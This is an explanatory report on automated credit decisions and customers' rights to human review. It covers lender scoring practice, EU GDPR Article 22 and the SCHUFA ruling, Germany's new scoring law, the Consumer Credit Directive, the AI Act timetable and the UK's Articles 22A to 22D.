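# Human review of automated credit decisions: legal rights, procedure and accountability

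## How automated credit decisions are made and what a human review is

An automated credit decision is one that software makes about a loan, credit limit or account by applying a lender's rules, and usually a statistical model, to data about the customer. The lender is any bank or other firm that grants the credit or runs the account. An adverse decision is a refusal of credit, a cut in a limit, materially worse terms, or the restriction or closure of an account. In a human review, a person who can change an adverse decision re-examines it.

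Credit scoring is older than most of the laws that now regulate it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises US national banks, told them in a bulletin that the first credit scoring models had appeared more than fifty years earlier. It praised the models as a fast and cheap way to make sound decisions, but warned that some banks used them for products or regions where the models had not been tested. Some laws now let a customer who is refused credit have a person review the decision, most often where no human had a meaningful part in it.

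### From application to decision

Suppose Marta applies online for an unsecured loan, one not backed by property such as a house or car. The lender first collects data about her. According to the OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for the agency's bank examiners, most banks take income, housing and employment details from the application and borrowing history from a credit bureau, a firm that collects credit data and sells scores to lenders.

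These data have gaps, which lenders fill with assumptions. Credit bureaus reliably report what a person owes but not always the monthly payment, so most banks estimate it, for example at 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the balance. If neither the credit report nor the application shows a housing cost, a bank often either verifies that the applicant has none or assumes a minimum rent, such as the OCC's example of $800 a month.

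Fixed policy rules come next, such as a minimum income or a ceiling on monthly payments as a share of monthly income. The OCC prescribes no ceiling; each bank chooses its own. Suppose Marta's lender uses 40 percent. She earns $4,000 a month, pays $300 on a car, owes $8,000 on a credit card and wants a loan that would cost her $350 a month. She lives with her parents, pays no rent and left the housing box empty, so the software enters $800. If the lender estimates her card payment at 2.5 percent of the balance, or $200, her payments total $1,650. That is 41.25 percent of her income, so she fails. At 1.5 percent, the card payment is $120 and the total is $1,570, so she passes with 39.25 percent. With her true housing cost of zero, even the higher card estimate leaves her at 21.25 percent, so she fails because of the $800 entry, not because of an error in the arithmetic or the ceiling.

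A more careful design would keep such a gap visible. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a research system in which a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, checks an application against one policy rule at a time and justifies each verdict with evidence from the file. Besides "compliant" and "non-compliant", its verdicts include a policy exception, missing information, and a rule that needs human judgement. That system would record Marta's empty box as missing information, whereas her lender's system turned it into a number like any other.

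Applying rules one at a time can also allow what the OCC calls risk layering, where several risks combine in one loan. A 72-month term, a car loan larger than the car's value, a borrower with a poor credit record and an unverified income may each be within policy, but the combination may be too risky. Some banks respond with tiered rules, such as a shorter maximum term when the loan is large relative to the car's value.

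An application that passes the rules goes to the model, which produces either a score, where higher is better, or a default probability, where higher is worse. The cut-off is the value beyond which the lender refuses automatically. The user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) gave participants a scenario in which a finance company scores requests for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100 on six financial factors. The company approves requests that score 50 or more and declines the rest, so a one-point difference can change the decision.

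A cut-off is easier to misread when it applies to a probability. In *CredWise* (2026), a research framework that no lender is reported to use, one applicant from a 2018 test set received a raw default probability of 0.90. Calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match how often people actually default, reduced this to 0.61. The threshold was 0.23, so the system classed the applicant as a future defaulter. If the calibration is good, about seven in ten applicants with a probability of 0.30 would repay, but a lender using 0.23 as its cut-off would refuse them all. This can be sound business, because one default may cost more than several good loans earn. A reviewer can find a wrong input, a misapplied rule, or a relevant fact that never reached the model, but cannot tell from the file which refused applicants would have repaid. Refusing one of them is not in itself an error.

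Managers set and adjust the cut-off. The OCC's 1997 bulletin mentions changing it as one response when a model's performance deteriorates. Lenders also run champion and challenger tests, which apply the current strategy to most accounts and a new one to a small group. A lender can therefore judge two similar applicants by different criteria on the same day, so a reviewer has to know which criteria applied.

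At the end of the process, the software approves the application, refuses it, or refers it to a person. The OCC describes four results, because a referred application comes with a recommendation to approve or decline, and a member of staff then underwrites it by hand. Secured loans usually get some manual attention anyway, because someone has to consider the value of the collateral. Many bank managers prefer to let the software decide as many applications as possible because that is cheaper.

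### The same machinery on existing customers

Marta's neighbour, who has had a credit card for ten years, goes through a similar process without applying for anything. Lenders use behavioural scoring, which is based on how a customer runs the account, to raise or cut limits, allow spending over the limit and renew credit. The OCC also includes freezes among these actions, and wants all of them controlled as tightly as the original decision to lend.

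Lenders can cut a customer's credit limit or close her account even if she has always paid on time. Large banks select whole segments of their portfolio for cuts or closures in response to economic conditions, and the OCC considers that it may be prudent to close accounts after long inactivity or a steep fall in the customer's credit score. A customer can therefore have her limit cut because of a debt at another lender or because of the group the lender has assigned her to.

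Fraud and money-laundering controls run alongside credit scoring. They look for signs that a payment, an identity or an account is not what it appears to be, and the customer's ability to repay is largely irrelevant. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), based on workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025, reports that fraud models work in real time and generate alerts, which expert investigators follow up. All the banks kept some human involvement. At some, a person took the final decision, while at others a person checked afterwards, for example when a client complained. Under the second arrangement, a customer who does not complain may never have a person look at the case.

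Money-laundering alerts can also lead a bank to freeze or close an account. US banks have duties under the Bank Secrecy Act and sanctions rules as well as consumer credit law, so a reviewer who knows only about lending may lack the authority or information to lift such a restriction.

### How much lending runs without a person

There appears to be no reliable published figure for the share of consumer credit decisions that lenders make without human involvement. The best general statement available is probably from the OCC, a US bank supervisor, which wrote in 2021 that most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic approvals or refusals. The OCC was describing ordinary practice in the United States and gave no percentage.

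The ECB's evidence is more recent and more tentative. According to one of its slides, banks "often" automate small retail loans; according to another, they "sometimes" do. For other loans, the models support human decisions. Of the nine banks that answered a question about a "human in the loop" for credit scoring, one had none, one had people review the AI's decisions manually, four used AI to support decisions but not to make them, and three chose "other". The banks reported all this about themselves, and the ECB warned in the accompanying newsletter against generalising from such a small sample. The workshops were also about AI, which is narrower than automation. A lender can automatically refuse thousands of people a day using a traditional scorecard and a cut-off score, which its managers would not call AI.

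The British figures also don't show what share of credit decisions are automated. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55 percent of their AI use cases and fully autonomous decision-making in 2 percent. A use case is one application of AI somewhere in a financial firm, so a tool that sorts the post counts the same as a model that decides every card application.

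Trade surveys make stronger claims about automation, but their figures disagree. In PYMNTS's *The State of Digital Lending Readiness* (2024), 70 percent of financial institutions described their consumer lending as mostly automated. Banking Day's *Credit decisions trend towards AI* reports a survey of ten countries in which 24 percent of lenders had automated their credit risk decisions. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, and both measured the share of lenders, though the share of decisions would be more useful. For existing customers, PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* surveyed 2,199 cardholders and found that 56 percent of recent limit increases came automatically. Here "automatically" means that the customer had not asked for the increase, and the survey does not establish whether an employee approved it.

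### What counts as a human review

Marta, whom the lender refused because of a rent she does not pay, asks for a person to look at her case again. This second look is a human review if the person who reopens the refusal has the authority to reverse it. EU and UK law use the term "human intervention" for the customer's right to bring a person into an automated decision, and apply their own legal tests to it. In everyday use, several other procedures have similar names, and a lender can offer most of them without reconsidering the case.

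An explanation would tell Marta that her payments were too high relative to her income. She needs to know that to object, but the explanation does not change the decision. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, on the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, lists clear explanations on request and effective review after the decision as separate requirements. The ECB found that at some banks the human in the loop did no more than explain the credit decision to customers who asked, which is not a review.

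Correcting the data does not change the decision until someone runs the application again. Marta can have the $800 replaced with zero, or a credit bureau can delete a debt that belongs to somebody else, and the customer may wrongly assume that the loan will now be approved. A complaint can cover more, such as delay, rudeness or the fairness of the lender's terms, and it can end with an apology or a payment without changing the refusal.

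A person also looks at the file in a referral, but the lender's own criteria trigger it, and it happens before there is any decision to review. The Berlin research institute HIIG describes front-desk employees, risk analysts and outside agencies working alongside the scoring models, and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. But the employee usually sees the machine's recommendation first, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. If Marta's application had gone to an underwriter who accepted "recommended decline" without asking where she lived, the mistake would have remained even though a person had handled her case.

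An override is a decision by a person that departs from the model's output. It can occur during a referral or a review, and it can go for or against the customer. The OCC calls the approval of someone below the cut-off a low-side override and the refusal of someone at or above it a high-side override. A bank calculates its low-side override rate by dividing the approvals below the cut-off by all applicants below the cut-off. If 1,000 people score below the cut-off and staff approve 30 of them, the rate is 3 percent.

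The override rate is a poor measure of review. Its denominator includes everyone who never asked for a review, and a review can succeed without an override. If the reviewer deletes the rent, runs the application again and the software approves it, Marta gets her loan without one. Overrides also make regulators uneasy for reasons that have little to do with the customer. In 1997 the OCC listed excessive overrides among the misuses of scoring models, because a bank that often ignores its model loses the consistency it bought the model for. A reviewer may feel pressure not to override when an applicant's figures are all correct and the argument for lending rests on judgement.

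### Who can change what

Three people may be accountable for Marta's refusal. The reviewer can change the outcome of her case. The decision owner is responsible within the lender for the model, rules and cut-off behind a class of decisions, and can change the rule that enters $800 whenever the housing box is empty. The accountable senior manager is an executive whose responsibility for the business area is recorded with the regulator, which can sanction them personally. This manager can change the staff, money and authority that the reviewer and decision owner have, or stop the automated process.

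A reviewer's correction can easily go no further than the case under review. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops let its models keep learning after deployment, so a corrected case does not improve the model unless someone reports it. Some banks have begun to do this through a feedback loop, in which the experts who act on the model's output report to those who maintain it. Without one, the system would apply the same $800 to the next applicant who lives with her parents.

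Most firms do assign these responsibilities to named people, at least on paper. JD Supra's *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*, a summary of the 2024 British survey, reports that 84 percent of firms hold named people responsible for their AI processes. These were typically executives (72 percent), developers and data scientists (64 percent) and users in the business areas (57 percent). The figures add up to far more than 100 percent, so many firms must name people at several levels, and a customer wrongly refused credit could find that each of them is responsible for a different part of the decision.

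## The right to review in the European Union

Suppose Marta lives in Germany, and the software refused her a loan because it counted rent she does not pay. Two EU laws may entitle her to a human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions made by software alone, about credit or anything else. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers only consumer credit, but its right to review applies even if an employee was involved in the refusal. The GDPR binds lenders directly, but a directive requires each member state to pass its own law, so Marta would rely on the German law that implements the directive.

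### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a prohibition in principle, although the wording suggests an objection that the customer has to raise. A lender can therefore breach it even if no customer complains, and must fit one of the exceptions before it starts refusing people automatically.

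Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 is not limited to artificial intelligence or statistical models. The fixed rule that refused Marta is automated processing, as is a score with a cut-off.

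Refusing a loan also clearly has a significant effect, but the effects of other adverse decisions vary. Freezing someone's only current account probably affects them more than refusing them a loan, while a small cut in a credit limit they never use may not affect them significantly.

"Solely" is harder to apply. If an employee has real influence on the outcome, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not cover it. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, explained this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised in 2018 and endorsed by its successor, the European Data Protection Board. Under the guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.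 If employees routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that issued them also handle complaints. A lender can assess its compliance better from what its employees do than from their job descriptions. It can check whether they see more than a score and a recommendation, how long they spend on each file, and how often they depart from the recommendation. An employee who signs 200 refusals a day and has never changed one probably has no real influence on the decisions.

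A lender may still take solely automated decisions under one of three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, EU or national law may authorise it, or the customer may have given explicit consent. Consent may be invalid if the customer cannot get the loan without giving it, so most lenders will turn to the contract exception. Under the guidelines, that exception does not apply if an effective and less intrusive method exists, because the automated decision is then not necessary. Manual review may be such a method, since lenders granted loans that way before they had scoring models. But a lender that answers thousands of applications within minutes can argue that it could not offer the same product any other way.

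The right to human review comes from Article 22(3) of the GDPR. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where national law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include the same rights. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds. Marta would therefore be entitled to a reviewer who considers that she lives with her parents and can change the decision because of it.

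Article 22(4) bars lenders from basing these decisions on data about health, ethnic origin, religion and other special categories, with narrow exceptions. Articles 13 to 15 require the lender to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and the CJEU's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerns how much the lender has to explain.

The GDPR therefore gives lenders an odd incentive to involve an employee before a decision is made. A lender that relies solely on software needs an exception and must offer human review, but one that has an employee take part beforehand owes no review under Article 22. If the employee's part is genuine, a person has already exercised some judgement in the customer's case, though possibly without hearing her side.

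### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates the probability that a person will repay by assigning her to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how they behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

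OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The Wiesbaden court had noticed that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic of the score. The lender might owe her that information, but lenders generally don't know how a bureau arrives at a score. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. A bureau that automatically calculates someone's probability of repayment takes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with that person.

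The Court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse credit in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, observed that a score was not obviously a decision, and that the Court settled the point by relying on this finding. The outcome could therefore differ for a lender that uses scores in another way.

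A lender can measure its reliance on the bureau's score by calculating its low-side override rate. A lender with a rate of 3 percent would struggle to show that it does not refuse "almost all" applicants below the cut-off, while one with a rate of 40 percent would have a much better argument. The calculation is harder for a lender that feeds the bureau's score into its own model along with twenty other factors. It would have to test how many refusals turn into approvals when only the bureau score changes.

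The Court found that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was automated, and it considered the lender's reliance on the score when deciding how strongly the score affected OQ. It did not examine the work of bank employees. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* correctly reports that the scores counted as solely automated decisions even if people at the banks took part, but it attributes this to those people following the scores in almost all cases. Whether a lender's own refusal was solely automated is a separate question, to which the guidelines on human involvement still apply.

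Under the ruling, the credit bureau itself needs an exception under Article 22. Since it usually has no contract with the people it scores, it has to rely on their consent or on national law. If it has neither, a lender that buys its scores is using ones the bureau was not allowed to calculate.

The ruling does not relieve the lender of its own duties. The CJEU did not need to decide whether the lender's refusal was a second automated decision, but recital 71 makes this hard to deny where software refuses everyone below the cut-off. In that case, a customer may ask both firms for human intervention. Only the lender can grant the loan, but it must rely on the bureau to correct the score. A lender that wants its reviewers to do more than repeat the score should therefore have a contract that requires the bureau to supply the main factors behind it.

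### Germany's scoring law

Before the ruling, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) regulated scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that section 31 could serve as the national law that Article 22 requires, because it covered only the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. Without waiting for an answer, the German government proposed a bill in 2024 to replace section 31 with a new section 37a.

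The Bundestag, the federal parliament, adopted a slightly altered version on 17 April 2026, attaching it to the act that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. According to *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), a statement by iff, a Hamburg research institute for financial services, section 37a gives credit bureaus an express basis in national law for scoring. In return, they may not use special categories of data, account information or addresses. The ban on addresses is a large change, because section 31 had forbidden only scores based exclusively on them.

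A bureau must also tell people who ask which personal data went into their score, how much weight each item had, which items mattered most, and what the score means. SCHUFA had refused to give OQ similar information. According to iff, which had recommended limits on the data, the new duty makes the previously very vague right to contest an automated decision more concrete. It also helps a lender's reviewer, because a customer can now bring the bureau's explanation to the review and point to the entry she thinks is wrong.

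The industry disagrees about whether section 37a settles the law. SCHUFA's *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (2024), an entry in the parliament's lobby register, welcomed the draft as a secure legal framework. *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), by CRIF, another credit bureau, called parts of the same draft contrary to EU law. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the ban on address and account data allowed no exceptions, endangered established methods of fraud prevention and worked against consumers' interests.

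Each of these organisations has a commercial stake, but the legal objection has some basis. The GDPR requires a firm's interests to be weighed against a person's rights, and the CJEU had warned that a member state using this exception may not fix the result of that weighing in advance. An absolute ban on a type of data arguably does so.

Another case could matter more. According to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, the regional court in Lübeck asked the CJEU on 4 September 2025 whether companies may pass customer data to credit bureaus in bulk without the customers' consent. If the CJEU says no, bureaus could lose much of the data behind their scores, whatever section 37a allows them to calculate.

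### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the broadest right to review in EU lending. The directive replaced one from 2008, and member states have had to apply national laws implementing it since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) requires them to give consumers a right to human intervention where the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

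Under the directive, a customer has a right to review whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of her data, and the European Parliament's summary describes the right in the same way. A bureau score, the lender's own model or an automatic check of payments against income is enough. A human signature does not remove the right, and neither does a careful assessment by an employee who had seen a score. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a customer may have to show that nobody at the lender had a real part in the decision, which she can hardly know.

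This right to review covers applications referred to an underwriter, which the GDPR often leaves out. In practice it covers nearly all consumer lending by banks, because few lenders now assess an application without a credit bureau or a computer. A lender must still offer the review even if it has spent years documenting human involvement in its decisions in order to keep them outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

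Human intervention under Article 18(8) has three parts. The consumer may obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. A lender that only explains its refusal has therefore provided just one of the three parts.

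The consumer may "request and obtain" the explanation but only "request" the review, so a lender might argue that it can refuse to carry out a review. A lender would be unwise to rely on this reading. It would leave the consumer with only a right to ask, and it fits badly with the provision's opening words, under which the consumer can request and obtain the intervention as a whole.

Under Article 18(9), a lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also tell her so, and explain that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision. "Based on" sounds narrower than "involves", so a lender might omit this notice if it thinks an employee made the decision. But Article 18(8) separately requires member states to ensure that consumers know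 of the right, so the safe course is to mention it in every refusal.

Other paragraphs of Article 18 limit what a reviewer can do, because they allow the lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations. A reviewer therefore has to replace a failed assessment with a better one, and cannot waive it or approve a loan out of sympathy. This is easy in Marta's case, because her payments fall well below the lender's ceiling once the reviewer deletes the rent. If an applicant's data are all correct, the reviewer has to look at her income, expenses and other financial circumstances and judge for himself whether she can repay.

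The reviewer should assess the application carefully, because under Article 18(7) the lender cannot later cancel the agreement or worsen its terms on the ground that the assessment was wrong, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. The lender must document its procedures and the information it used, so the reviewer should have a record to work from.

The directive protects consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession, and it generally excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000. It does cover credit below €200, which its predecessor left out. iff regards this as the most important change because it brings in much of "buy now, pay later" shopping. If software refuses a customer credit for a small purchase at an online checkout, the customer may therefore be entitled to a review.

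Germany's implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), exempts deferred payment if the seller gives customers no more than 50 days to pay, charges nothing for it and uses no third party to provide the credit. The limit is 14 days for large online sellers. Customers who are refused such an arrangement have to rely on the GDPR instead.

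Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France met the first deadline with an ordinance of 2 September 2025. Germany missed it, as the Bundestag did not pass its act until April 2026. The law gazette published the act on 18 May, six months before it took effect. iff notes that the directive fully harmonises the law, so Germany generally could not make its rules stricter or weaker than the directive's.

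The new German rules oblige lenders to notify a refusal without delay and to examine creditworthiness thoroughly. Under a rule in the Bundesgesetzblatt, banks also may not tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve, which should make reviewers more independent. Loans that already existed on 20 November 2026 stay largely under the old law, so the reviewer needs to check the date of the agreement as well as the type of customer.

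In a member state with no national law implementing a directive, a consumer generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. She can still use Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge a solely automated refusal.

### The AI Act and the proposal to amend Article 22

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 14 therefore requires human oversight of these systems, and Article 26 places duties on the firms that use them. The main addition for customers is Article 86, which lets anyone significantly harmed by a decision demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

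Article 86 of the AI Act does not give borrowers a right to have a decision reconsidered. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, so it adds little for consumers, who can obtain one under the Consumer Credit Directive, but it could help business borrowers more. Article 86 covers only AI systems, so a lender with a traditional scorecard may argue that the Act does not apply to it.

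The timetable for the high-risk duties has also changed. They were originally due to apply in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted during the negotiations. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council failed to agree in April but reached a deal in May that included a clear timetable for high-risk systems, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

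The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The date from which a customer can use Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the high-risk classification. Until December 2027, a customer would do better to rely on the GDPR or the directive.

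On the same day, the Commission published a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Its change to Article 22 would allow a solely automated decision even where a person could have taken it, which would settle the argument about the contract exception in favour of lenders. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, opposed this, arguing in a position paper that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026).

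The opponents made some progress in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations on 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. The text is still under negotiation, so the change could return before Parliament and Council agree on a final version. Unless they adopt the change, Article 22 applies as it stands, including the uncertainty about "necessary".

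### Three refusals

The Consumer Credit Directive is the easiest place to start when a request for review arrives, because the lender can usually see at once whether the customer is a consumer and whether software processed her data. Article 22 of the GDPR takes longer to apply because it depends on what an employee actually did.

In December 2026 Jonas applies online for a loan of €2,000. The lender's software refuses him because his bureau score is below the cut-off. He has a right to review under the national law implementing the directive, and also under Article 22(3) if the lender relies on the contract exception or on consent. Because the software refuses everyone below the cut-off, the lender draws strongly on the score, so Jonas can also ask the bureau for a review.

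The reviewer must do more than confirm that the score is below the cut-off. The directive requires an assessment of income and expenses, and Article 18(11) prohibits lenders from basing it only on credit history. If Jonas's score reflects only how he repaid past debts, the original refusal probably broke the directive.

If the software recommends a refusal and a clerk signs it, whether Article 22 applies depends on the clerk's role. The decision was not solely automated if she read the file, could have approved the loan and sometimes does approve loans that the software recommends refusing. If she signs whatever the software recommends, the decision was solely automated. The GDPR makes the lender responsible for demonstrating compliance, so the lender must be able to prove its account of her role. The directive gives Jonas a right to review in either case because software was involved in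 the assessment, and the lender should not delay that review while it disputes whether Article 22 applies.

Elena is a self-employed carpenter who wants to borrow €15,000 for a new machine. Because the loan is for her business, she is not a consumer and has no right under the directive. German consumer loan rules also apply only where a business lends to a consumer. The GDPR still protects her, since it covers individuals whether or not they are in business, and data about her income and debts are personal data. If software alone refused the loan, Article 22 protects her, and she can demand human intervention where the lender relies on a contract or consent.

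If an employee with real influence made the decision, Elena has no right to a review by the lender under either law. If the employee relied strongly on her personal bureau score, she can still challenge the score with the bureau. If she had applied through a limited company, even Article 22 would not normally apply, because the GDPR does not protect companies. It could still help her if the lender had refused the company because of an automated score of Elena herself, for example as the loan's guarantor.

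## The right to review in the United Kingdom and other countries

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law, known as the UK GDPR. Its Article 22 closely matched the EU's for several years. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. If Marta had applied to a British lender, it could have used software to refuse her without first having to qualify for an exception. It would still have had to give her a human review if she asked for one.

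The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. A reviewer therefore needs to check the date of the refusal, because the old Article 22 still governs one made on 4 February 2026.

### Articles 22A to 22D

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The articles apply only if the decision is also significant, under the same test as the EU's Article 22. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or creditworthiness. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender whose underwriters see little besides the score will find it harder to show that the underwriters were meaningfully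 involved.

The old Article 22 had no such definition, but regulators already expected human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The larger change is that lenders can now base solely automated decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, including their own legitimate interests if the customer's interests do not outweigh them. The old article allowed these decisions only under the same three exceptions as the EU's. The argument over whether a contract makes automation "necessary" continues in the EU but has therefore lost most of its importance in Britain. If a lender relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 gives the customer a right to object.

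Article 22B(4) rules out one legal ground for solely automated decisions, "recognised legitimate interests", which is a list of purposes that Parliament approved in advance. The list includes preventing crime, but a lender whose software freezes accounts over suspected fraud must still rely on another ground or involve a person before the freeze.

Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision. The lender must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old Article 22(3) listed only the last three, and only for decisions based on contract or consent.

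A separate procedure covered decisions that the law required or authorised. Under section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the firm had to notify the person in writing. The person then had one month to ask the firm to reconsider the decision or make a new one that was not solely automated. The firm normally had a month to respond. Most lenders probably never used this procedure, because they relied on contract or consent. The 2025 Act abolished it, and Article 22C sets no deadline for the customer's request.

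Article 22C also leaves "human intervention" undefined. The same Act lets police and other law enforcement bodies skip the safeguards in some cases, provided that they reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement", but Article 22C does not set that standard for lenders. A British customer who argues that her reviewer lacked the authority to change the decision therefore has to rely on the article's purpose and the regulator's guidance.

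Ministers can fill such gaps by making regulations under Article 22D. These can specify when human involvement counts as meaningful, which decisions count as significant and what the safeguards must include. The regulations cannot amend Article 22C itself, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them.

### Special category data

British law still prohibits the use of special category data, such as data about health or religion, by default. A lender can come across these data without asking for them when it reads an applicant's bank transactions, which may show union subscriptions, donations to a mosque or payments to a clinic.

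Article 22B prohibits a significant, solely automated decision based even partly on such data unless the lender meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision is based entirely on data whose processing the customer has explicitly agreed to. The word "entirely" makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose a lender has Marta's consent to read her transactions but relies on legitimate interests to process her credit bureau file. The lender does not appear to meet the condition, because her consent covers only some of the data.

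Under the second condition, the decision must be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law, and the processing must also serve a substantial public interest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists 23 possible public interest conditions in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Some concern fraud and money laundering, but none concerns ordinary judgements about whether someone can repay. A lender will usually do better to keep special category data out of the model or to have a person take a real part in the decision. The ICO updated its general guidance on special category data in November 2026, partly to clarify this point.

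### The ICO's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. It consulted on the draft until 29 May (ICO, 2026) but had not published a final version by late November. In July, its list of planned *Technology* guidance gave the date as winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November on online advertising, still called its work on automated decisions forthcoming, as did the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* later that month. The ICO will withdraw its older guidance only when the new version is final, according to the draft's landing page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Until then, lenders have the older guidance, which covers a repealed article, and a draft that may still change.

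A statutory code of practice will follow, but it will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

The draft treats "decision" more narrowly than its general definition suggests. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision involves some evaluation of personal information. Software that only applies a simple rule set by a human may not be making one. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses which payment cards it accepts and has a machine reject the rest. A lender might argue that its ceiling of 40 percent is the same kind of rule, and that its managers made the decision when they set it.

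This argument looks weak in Marta's case. The software had to estimate or assume some of the figures it compared with her income, so it evaluated her circumstances. The argument is stronger for a rule that rejects everyone under 18. The draft leaves room for dispute about cases between these two, and a lender would be unwise to refuse reviews on the basis of a payment card example.

The ICO, like recital 71 of the EU GDPR, treats the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. It says that freezing an account over suspected fraud can be significant too, and separate rules on account closure may also apply. Whether a cut in a credit limit is significant depends more on the customer. Unless a lender can reliably tell which customers a cut would seriously affect, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

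### Who counts as meaningfully involved

Under the draft, as under the EU guidelines, the person involved should consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision. They should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO expects all this for every decision, along with a record of what the person did. The law firm Slaughter and May observes in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that the draft puts more emphasis on the person's capacity than the earlier guidance did.

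If software refuses 10,000 applicants and underwriters spot-check 500 of the refusals, the other 9,500 are still solely automated decisions. For a decision not to be solely automated, a person must be involved before the lender applies it to the customer. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

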